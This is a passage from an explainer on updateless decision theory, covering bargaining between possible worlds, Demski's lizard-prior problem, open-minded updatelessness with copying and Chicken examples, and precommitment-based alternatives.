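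He suggests treating the two outcomes as parties to a bargain. Suppose Omega will come only five times and you start with $500. If you pay n times, you end up with $500 − $100n on tails and $500 + $10,000n on heads. You maximise your average wealth by paying all five times, which leaves you with nothing on tails. A standard bargaining rule instead maximises the product of the two amounts. Under that rule you pay twice, because $300 × $20,500 is slightly more than the $200 × $30,500 from paying three times. The rule therefore limits how much you give up in one world for the sake of the other. But with an even prior, maximising the product is the same as maximising the average logarithm of wealth, so an ordinary UDT agent whose utility was logarithmic in money would also pay twice.

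### Priors too poor to trust

An agent's prior can also contain worlds whose rewards it would be absurd to keep pursuing. Demski imagines someone whose prior gives a 50% chance to living on Earth and 50% to living among lizards who admire agents that update. The lizards will reward her if she is the kind of person who would refuse Omega on Earth. She can see that she is on Earth, but under UDT the lizard world keeps its prior weight. If Omega's usual offer is worth $4,950 in advance and the lizards' reward is worth more than that, she refuses. This is the same problem as No-mega's, but here it affects whether an agent can learn, because an agent that needs to learn what kind of world it is in has to start with a broad prior, which will contain many strange worlds like this one.

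One reader replied that agents who update can have silly priors too, such as a belief that a god will reward them after death for never eating apples. Demski agreed but thinks UDT has a worse problem, because an updating agent disregards the lizards once she sees that she is on Earth, while a UDT agent always takes them into account. Another reader suggested that lizards who punish updating might balance those who reward it, but Demski doubts that such possibilities would cancel exactly.

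A prior can also leave out an important possibility. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin consider agents who later become aware of one. A closed-minded agent ignores it and keeps to its existing plan. An open-minded agent works out what prior it should have started with, given everything it can now conceive of, and follows the policy it should have committed to under that prior. This differs from ordinary updating, which only redistributes probability among possibilities the agent already had in mind.

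Copying makes open-mindedness especially important. If someone duplicates a sleeping person who has never heard of duplication, her old prior contains no world with two of her in it, so she can't use it to work out what two of her should do. UDT is supposed to work without foresight, but here it does so only if she can add the missing worlds afterwards. Her copy must also give those worlds the same or similar probabilities, or the two may calculate different policies. Macé and colleagues leave open how an agent should choose those probabilities. They mention a popular rule that keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities, but it doesn't determine the probability of a new one. Critics also point out that thinking of a new possibility can be a reason to change the old ratios.

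Macé and colleagues use the game of Chicken to show how open-minded agents can be exploited. A driver faces an opponent who predicts her policy perfectly and moves first. If she would never swerve, he swerves and she gets 0. If she would swerve when he drives straight at her, he does so and she gets −1. A crash gives her −10. At first she assumes that every opponent is like this, so she plans never to swerve. Then her opponent drives straight at her, and it occurs to her for the first time that he might be a reckless driver who never swerves. If her revised prior gives probability p to reckless drivers, never swerving is worth −10p and swerving is worth −1, so she should swerve if p is above 1/10. But an ordinary opponent can foresee this and drive straight at her to put the idea in her head. She then swerves and gets −1, where a closed-minded driver would have got 0.

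Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both avoid this kind of exploitation and follow the best policy by its revised prior. When the two conflict, they prefer following the best policy. A closed-minded driver who meets someone really reckless will crash, even though she now understands a possibility that would have led her to plan differently.

*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* proposes a more conventional alternative, an EDT agent that uses everything it knows now to choose commitments for the future and adds to them as it learns more. It should do well in problems like Newcomb's if it foresees them. But if it could rewrite itself from the moment of its creation, it might make permanent commitments while it knew almost nothing, and if it waited, it would keep whatever updates it had made in the meantime. Because it relies on ordinary precommitment,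 it needs an earlier self who foresees the problem and can bind its successors. A selfish agent of this kind would therefore keep the pleasure if the incubator created it with the chooser's sign already in front of it.
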